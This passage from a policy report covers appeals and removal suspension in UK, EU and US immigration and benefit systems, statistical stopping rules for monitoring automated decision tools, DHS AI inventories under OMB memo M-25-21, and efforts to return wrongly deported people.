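Britain has tried removing people first in this second kind of case. A 2014 law let the Home Office deport foreign offenders before they appealed on human rights grounds, if it certified that removal would not cause serious irreversible harm or otherwise breach their rights. In *Kiarie and Byndloss* (2017), two men with drug convictions and families in Britain challenged their certificates. The UK Supreme Court ruled both certificates unlawful because the men could not appeal effectively from Kenya and Jamaica. They would struggle to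 instruct a lawyer, obtain expert evidence about their risk of reoffending or pay for a video link to the hearing.

The figures before the Court supported this. The Home Office had issued 1,175 certificates to foreign offenders by the end of 2016, but only 72 people were known to have appealed from abroad, and none had yet won. Some may have had hopeless cases, but one would also expect few appeals if appealing from abroad is too difficult. The Court of Appeal followed this judgment when it ruled on the English-test removals.

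The judgment did not ban the policy, and in 2023 the government restarted "deport now, appeal later" for eight countries. In August 2025 it announced an extension to 23, with people joining their hearings by video. A reliable video link resolves part of the Supreme Court's objection, but it does not cover the cost of a lawyer or an expert. A parent who wins after a year abroad has still missed that year with her children. The policy does not apply to asylum claims.

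### The EU rules since June 2026

The EU's Asylum Procedure Regulation, which has applied since 12 June 2026, suspends removal automatically in some cases and requires the applicant to request a stay in others. An applicant can normally remain in the country until the deadline for appealing has passed and, if she appeals, until the court decides. Member states must give her between two weeks and a month to appeal in an ordinary case, but only five to ten days in many accelerated ones.

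People refused in an accelerated or border procedure generally lose the automatic right to stay during the appeal, although unaccompanied children in the border procedure keep it. The others have at least five days to ask the court for permission to stay, and in most cases officials cannot remove them before the court answers. This limit on removal fixes the fault found in *Gebremedhin*, but applicants still have to find a lawyer and make a convincing request within days.

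Asylum applicants go into the accelerated procedure if 20% or fewer of EU decisions on people of their nationality grant protection, unless conditions have changed or the figure does not represent people like them. A group with a 20% grant rate may still include many people with valid claims. Grant rates also change quickly, as they did for Syrians in Britain.

### The British Bill

British law prevents the Home Office from removing most people while their asylum appeal is pending. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which is not yet law, would change who hears the appeal and how soon removal can follow. It went from the Commons to the Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

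The UK's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* would replace the First-tier Tribunal in these cases with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The Home Secretary would appoint its chair and first chief executive, and the chief executive would appoint the adjudicators who decide appeals. A person who loses could appeal to the Upper Tribunal or ask the authority to review its decision. If a decision can be appealed to the Upper Tribunal, nobody could challenge it in court any other way.

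That limit is narrower than the one in the original Bill. ILPA's *Immigration and Asylum Bill 2026 House of Commons, Second Reading Briefing* (2026), from an association of immigration lawyers, objected in July that the authority's rulings on procedure would escape judicial review altogether. In the November text, the limit applies only to decisions that people can appeal, which appears to meet at least part of this objection. UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026) records one amendment proposed by MPs that would have removed the limit on judicial review and another that would have abolished the appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Neither change is in the Bill that left the Commons.

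The Bill also brings removal closer to the end of the appeal. The government set out new notice rules in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2026) a week before the Bill went to the Lords. As tabled, the rules would let the Home Office give a person notice of removal at least five working days before their appeal rights run out. It could then remove them at any time in the next six months, after telling them the date and destination. The rules would set no minimum time between telling them this and the flight.

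A person who does not appeal loses the right to do so when the deadline passes. The Home Office could therefore send its notice of removal with the refusal letter, and someone who never received the envelope could be on a plane soon after the deadline without having known about the refusal, the chance to appeal or the planned removal.

The government's main reason for the appeals reform is delay. Refugee & Migrant Justice's *Written Evidence to the Public Bill Committee* reports that 87,400 asylum cases were waiting for an appeal at the end of March 2026, with an average wait of 67 weeks. In a speech published by Westminster Brief, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that asylum support had cost £4.7 billion in a single year. The Home Office's assessment of the Bill's effects, *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), argues that the appeals authority could recruit more adjudicators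 than there are judges, decide appeals faster and allow people to be removed immediately when their appeals fail. It rates the reform's overall effect as "uncertain" because the plans are unfinished.

The government also wants to stop people from raising new claims at the last minute to delay a flight. Officials could require a person to give all her reasons for staying, with evidence, by a deadline. According to the Home Office's *Migrants exploiting human rights laws targeted in fresh reforms* (2026), raising something later without a good reason could damage her credibility. Some people do hold back claims, but ILPA points out that trauma and fear of traffickers also delay disclosure, and that only 27% of detainees in a spring 2026 survey had a lawyer. Rehaag's results from Canada support ILPA on this point, at least for claims involving gender and sexuality.

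Critics also doubt the authority's independence. The Home Office is a party to every appeal, and ILPA notes that the lower grade of adjudicator would not need a legal qualification. Electronic Immigration Network's *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny* reports Amnesty's view that the Home Office's aim of faster removals should not shape the body that judges its decisions. The Home Office replies that trained adjudicators will decide independently, and the Bill bars ministers from using special access to influence particular cases.

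The Home Secretary could still ask the authority to decide a case by a certain date. The authority could refuse only if the date was not reasonably practicable or not in the interests of justice, according to ILPA's reading of the July text. Public Law Project's *Immigration and Asylum Bill parliamentary briefing* (2026) warns that such requests could lead to rushed decisions and permanent harm. The UN refugee agency supports faster appeals but fears that the new system may make them less fair, the Electronic Immigration Network reports.

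### Counting the people each design protects

Suppose an authority wrongly refuses 100 people. Sixty of them appeal, and the tribunal corrects 54 of those decisions. If an appeal automatically suspends removal, 46 people are still wrongly removed, because 40 did not appeal and six lost. If people are removed before their appeals are heard, all 100 are wrongly removed, although some may return later.

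For stays that must be requested, we can use the American finding that courts refused a stay in about half of the appeals that later succeeded.

| Design | Protected in time | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | 54 | 46 |
| Stay on request | 27 | 73 |
| Removal first | 0 | 100 |

Suspension does not help the 40 people who did not appeal. If legal advice helped 20 of them to appeal, and they succeeded at the same rate, the tribunal would correct 72 decisions and only 28 people would be wrongly removed. The British Bill now has a clause on increasing the availability of advice and representation. The clause's value will depend on whether people get a lawyer or only information on how to find one.

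Suspension also delays the removal of people whom the authority rightly refused. Suppose there are 400 of them and 240 appeal, bringing the total to 300 appeals. The Home Office reports spending £4 billion on asylum support in 2024–25 and counted 98,000 people on support in March 2026, so a year's support costs very roughly £40,000 per person. If everyone who appeals needs support for 67 weeks, the total cost is about £15.5 million, or £290,000 for each of the 54 people protected.

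This is a high estimate, because some people support themselves and the state could not remove all the others immediately. Travel documents can take months, and some countries refuse to take people back. But the sum is large enough to explain why governments look for alternatives to suspension.

Most of the bill comes from the length of the wait. If the tribunal decided the same appeals in 20 weeks, the bill would fall to about £4.6 million, or £85,000 per person protected. The government is right that faster appeals would save a lot of money, and they would also spare refugees a year of uncertainty. But if the faster body corrected 36 decisions instead of 54, another 18 people would be wrongly removed, and the cost per person protected would rise to about £130,000.

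In asylum cases, spending £290,000 to keep someone from persecution or torture is still defensible, and European human rights law does not let a state save the money by removing the person before hearing the challenge. The same cost is harder to defend for a student who could safely return and restart a course. For her, a stay on request may be enough, provided that the state cannot remove her before a judge rules on the request.

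### Suspending decisions only when AI was used

A government that will not suspend every decision could suspend only those in which AI played a part. One argument for this is that the authority chose to use a tool whose errors it may not have measured, so it should bear the burden of waiting while someone checks the decision. The authority would also have a reason to test the tool properly if good results could end the automatic suspension.

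Delaying removal only when AI was used in the decision would protect too few people. Suppose 100 people receive wrong decisions, 60 of them appeal, and AI was used in 20 of those 60 cases. If the tribunal corrects 18 of the 20, 82 people are still wrongly removed, compared with 46 under a general rule. An applicant faces the same danger whether a language model left out her brother's detention or a tired caseworker overlooked it. The EU's 20% rule can also disadvantage someone because of a group statistic, without any AI.

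The rule would be hard to enforce too. Asylum applicants in Britain do not learn that their caseworker received an AI summary, so they could not know that they were entitled to stay while their challenge is heard. Authorities and lawyers would argue over whether the rule covers translation or search tools. An agency might also classify its software as something other than AI, much as the Home Office already insists that its enforcement tool does not make decisions.

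The use of AI makes more sense as an additional trigger for suspension where suspension would not otherwise apply. Since 2022, for example, people whose asylum claims the Home Office certifies as clearly unfounded have had no right of appeal. The Home Office could choose not to certify a claim if the caseworker used an AI summary, unless a second official had first read the whole transcript. Similarly, benefit payments could continue until an official has looked at evidence beyond the automated match, whether or not the claimant has asked for a hearing.

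## Monitoring, halting and repairing

Suspending a decision protects people who challenge it, but a faulty tool also harms people who never bring a challenge. The authority therefore has to look for faults after launch, stop using the tool when it finds one, and revisit the cases of everyone the fault may have affected. It should write the rules for this before launch, because managers will be reluctant to stop a tool and let the backlog grow.

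### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose a benefit agency uses a tool that recommends 2,000 terminations a month. The agency approved the tool after a trial in which 2% of its recommendations were wrong. Each month, reviewers from outside the team that runs the tool pick 200 recommendations at random and decide those cases again from the original evidence. If nine or more recommendations are wrong, the agency stops using the tool for terminations.

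At an error rate of 2%, the reviewers would find four errors on average, and chance alone would produce nine or more in about one month in 50. A limit much lower than nine would often stop a tool that had not changed. The table shows how quickly a limit of nine would catch a tool that had got worse.

| True error rate | Chance of a stop in one month | Chance of a stop within three months |
|---|---|---|
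| 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 4% | 41% | 79% |
| 6% | 85% | More than 99% |

If the error rate doubled to 4%, the tool could easily run for another two or three months before the checks stopped it, making 80 wrong recommendations a month. Checking 400 cases a month, with a limit of 15 errors, would raise the chance of a stop in the first month to almost two-thirds. At two hours a case, this would take seven reviewers instead of four. The reviewers should finish before any payments stop, so that everyone in that month's batch is protected if the sample fails the check.

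A monthly sample is too slow for removals, so a single confirmed wrongful removal should pause every removal that relied on the same tool until someone has found the cause. Small groups also need their own error limit. For example, the reviewers could check at least 20 cases a month in which the person used an interpreter, and stop using the tool for that group if three or more are wrong. With 20 cases, a tool with a 2% error rate would reach that limit by chance in fewer than one month in 100, while a tool with a 20% error rate would reach it in about four months out of five.

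The stop should be automatic, so that no manager has to choose between the rule and a savings target. An inspector or a judge should also be able to order a stop. A senior official outside the programme could restart the tool once developers have fixed the fault and the tool has passed a new test. During a stop, the tool can keep approving people if the fault doesn't affect approvals. Officials can decide the remaining cases by hand, though some people will wait longer.

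The agency also needs to know whom the tool affected. For each case, it should record the tool's version and output, the official who saw the output, and the outcome, so that it can find everyone affected by searching a database.

### The US federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. A tool can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. According to a footnote, however, AI can contribute to such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

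The memo does not cover software that follows only human-written rules. It therefore might not apply to a federal system like Michigan's fraud software, or to the name search that led to foreign students losing their records.

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the tool's purpose, data quality, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and says when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train operators, monitor the tool and ensure suitable human oversight. Affected people must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this for existing tools or "safely discontinue" them.

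| Question | The stopping rule above | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Reviewers outside the team | The agency, with an internal reviewer for the impact assessment |
| How often? | Monthly | Periodically, where feasible |
| Which result stops the tool? | Nine errors in 200 | No number; the agency needs a plan for a tool that performs poorly |
| Who can prevent a stop? | Nobody, until the tool passes a new test | The chief AI officer can waive requirements |
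| How does the agency find affected people? | It searches its records | No duty to look for people who do not appeal |

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the memo's requirements if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that the waiver is still justified. These limits are useful, but under the memo the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant tool needs another legal basis to sue.

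The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has gone further. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's internal AI directive, in force since September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, objected that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the White House's reporting rules should still apply to high-impact tools.

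### The Homeland Security inventories

Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. The DHS inventory of January 2026 had 238 entries, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. The department classed 55 as high-impact and 134 as not. It separately classed the other 49 as uses that the memo presumes to be high-impact but that officials had "determined" were not.

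Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app, was on the high-impact list. ICE had used it since May 2025, but eight months later DHS still listed its testing, impact assessment, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress. The memo's deadline was in April, so this was not yet a breach, but officers were scanning people before the agency had finished assessing how the app might harm them. Privacy officers had also found that the app needed a privacy impact assessment, but ICE apparently decided not to publish one of its own, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*.

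The department published an update in July, three months after the deadline. For Mobile Fortify, the update states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gives no results or error rate, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether ICE met the requirements by 3 April or should have stopped using the app.

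FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several other changes.

| Tool | Change in July 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, run by the border agency | No longer high-impact; safeguard details deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, which searches visa applicants' data | No longer high-impact | It is an advanced search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
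| ICE's licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025 | Moved back to a pilot; safeguard details deleted | None |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Now high-impact, with an appeal process marked "not applicable" | None |

The licence plate entry matters because pilot projects are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short. The "not applicable" entry is hard to justify for a tool that could contribute to someone missing a flight or being detained. But the update also contained better disclosures. Bowman praised the entry for an ICE translation tool. That entry named the supplier, the risks and the precautions, although ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

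The department usually explains a lower classification by saying that the tool only supports a decision. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) quotes the department's reasoning for ELITE, which extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records. The department argues that ELITE produces only address data, which is not a principal basis for anything that significantly affects a person. Officers check the addresses before they act.

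Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that people cannot review an output independently of its influence on them, because the tool has already selected what to show and what to leave out. Applied strictly, this argument would make almost any search engine high-impact. An officer can also compare an address with the warrant it came from. But if officers go to a house because ELITE produced its address, the output is a principal basis for the visit. If the address is out of date, armed officers will arrive at the home of the family living there now.

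### What outside checks could see

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards of transparency. The two findings can be reconciled because they rest on different tests. GAO checked whether the information was there, and an entry of "in progress" counts as an answer, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could judge a tool's risks from that information. GAO's finding also came before the department deleted safeguard details in July.

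Even this limited result came more than two years after GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that DHS complete its inventory. Auditors can learn much more by examining a single tool. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared a DHS tool that detects personal data in cybersecurity reports with 11 good practices. The department followed four fully, five partly and two not at all, including checking whether its data was reliable. Within a year, it had carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations. Mobile Fortify would be a better subject for such an audit, because its mistakes can lead to someone's detention.

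Inspectors and litigants have found AI tools that the public inventories left out. In February 2025, the DHS inspector general reported that 66 uses were missing, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Campaigners who sued for records learned that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory showed 23, Lawfare reports. Neither discovery showed how often the tools were wrong. Sworn testimony in the Oregon lawsuit did reveal two wrong matches by Mobile Fortify, but it covered only one woman's case.

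Stopping an automated tool can take years. Britain's Home Office introduced a visa-sorting algorithm in 2015. In 2017 the borders inspectorate, which could visit visa offices and read case files, warned that the algorithm's ratings could influence officials' decisions, but the inspectorate could only make recommendations. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, then challenged the tool in court as discriminatory. They knew much less than the inspectors about how it worked, but they could ask a judge to declare it unlawful. The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before the court ruled.

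The challenge protected future applicants, but the Home Office had already been using the tool for five years. Because the case ended without a judgment, no court ordered the Home Office to reopen earlier refusals. Anyone refused a visa after a biased rating would have had to apply again, and a new visa could not make up for a wedding or funeral they had missed.

### Reopening every affected decision

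Retiring a tool does not correct its past mistakes. ICE began using Hurricane Score in 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond, and retired it in 2026. Someone with a wrongly high score may remain under stricter supervision unless ICE reviews her case.

Authorities have usually rechecked decisions only when the people affected came forward. Telangana rechecked ration cards only for families who applied, which left out most of the affected families. Michigan instead reviewed all its fraud findings, including those nobody had appealed. Michigan's method is much better, because people who did not understand the first decision are unlikely to understand an invitation to contest it.

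Reopening every case can be slow. In the earlier example, suppose the error rate was 4% from the start and the third monthly check stops the tool. The agency can cancel that month's 2,000 recommendations, but up to 4,000 terminations have already taken effect. The agency should not infer from the first two passed checks that those terminations were sound, because a tool with a 4% error rate passes a monthly check 59% of the time. Reviewing all 4,000 would take 20 reviewers more than three months.

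Many families could not wait that long, so the agency should look for a pattern in the errors. If most of the errors involve wages averaged over a quarter, and 600 of the 4,000 cases used such averages, the agency can restore those 600 payments at once and finish reviewing the cases in about two weeks. It can then review the rest, starting with people who have lost a home or a carer. In a deportation system, people with a flight booked should come first.

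If an authority does not look for the people affected by its errors, their cases may become known only by accident. In 2026, an immigration officer unexpectedly testified in a Baltimore court that the government had deported more than 100 asylum seekers in breach of a settlement, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Wrongfully Deported More Than 100 Asylum Seekers* (2026).

### Bringing people back

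Reopening a deportation case helps much less if the person is still abroad. The recent American cases below do not appear to involve AI, but a person wrongly deported because of an incorrect AI match would face the same obstacles. There seems to be no published count of people who have returned.

Several people deported from the United States have been brought back. A Guatemalan man known as O.C.G. returned on 4 June 2025, the first person the Trump administration had brought back on a judge's order (Romero, 2025, *Trump administration, for 1st time, returns wrongly deported migrant to US*). Officials had sent him to Mexico, which sent him on to Guatemala, although an American judge had barred his deportation there. His lawyers say he went into hiding in Guatemala (Michigan Public, 2026). Kilmar Abrego Garcia returned on 6 June, 83 days after his deportation. He then faced smuggling charges,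 which he denies (Foreign Policy in Focus, *Where Legal Challenges Are Helping Deportees*). Maria de Jesus Estrada Juarez, who had temporary protection because she came to the United States as a child, spent more than a month in Mexico before she returned (PBS, *'This is my home,' says DACA recipient deported then returned to U.S.*).

Others were still waiting to be returned at the last report. The government deported a Phoenix man to Equatorial Guinea in April 2026, and a judge ordered his return in October (Bregel (2026), in *Judge orders Arizona man returned from Africa after 'unlawful' deportation*). At the end of that month, the judge told officials to appear in court unless they could prove he was on his way (Bregel (2026), in *Judge to U.S. officials*). A judge had protected Kenis Lopez from return to Nicaragua, but the government sent him to the Central African Republic in August.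 He was afraid to go outside there when another judge ordered his return to the United States on 30 October (Cameron (2026), in *ICE ordered to return man deported to African nation*).

A court order may also come too late or have no effect. Less than two months after wrongly deporting Melgar-Salmeron to El Salvador, the government told a court that it could not find him, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration repeatedly obstructs or refuses to comply with court orders*. In September 2026, a judge found the government in contempt for twice deporting a man seeking asylum to El Salvador despite three court orders, ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026) reported.

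The Trump administration often argues that anyone without legal status is subject to removal, even when its lawyers have admitted a mistake. In one case, it apologised in court for deporting a woman to Honduras despite a judge's order. It still refused to let her return, because she had been under a removal order since 2015 (Axios' *5 of the most-botched deportations of Trump 2.0* (2026)). This argument has some force, since a person deported too early might have lost her case anyway. But nobody can know that until a court has heard her, and she may be unable to take part from abroad.

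Courts have ordered partial remedies for harm to a whole group. In February 2026, Judge James Boasberg ruled in the case of 137 Venezuelans whom the US government had sent to a prison in El Salvador. He ordered the government to pay for the return of any who were by then outside Venezuela (OPB, *Federal judge orders return of Venezuelan migrants deported to El Salvador*, 2026). The men had left the prison in an exchange that sent them home to Venezuela, so the order excluded those who had stayed there. Anyone who accepted the offer would go back into custody while he continued his case (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Orders US to Aid Return of Some Deported Migrants*, 2026).

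### Which losses repair reached

Repair worked best when the harm came from an entry in the government's own records. Michigan could cancel fraud findings, Australia could cancel Robodebt bills and ICE could restore student records without the people affected having to do anything. Returning money was harder because the state had to find people who had moved.

Repair worked much less well for people abroad. Their return depended on travel documents, officials' cooperation and usually a lawyer who could get a judge to keep pressing those officials. Those who came back regained the chance to argue their case, but not always their freedom. No order could undo O.C.G.'s time in hiding or Abrego Garcia's 83 days away from his family. A government should therefore not remove someone before their challenge is heard on the grounds that it can bring them back.

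Compensation can make up for part of the remaining harm, but most people will not get it if they have to apply. In Michigan's settlement, only 39% of those eligible claimed. An authority with good records could automatically pay a fixed sum for each week a person was wrongly kept abroad or without a benefit, and let her claim more for an injury or a lost home. If the money came from the budget of the agency that used the tool, the agency would also have a reason to stop using it sooner.
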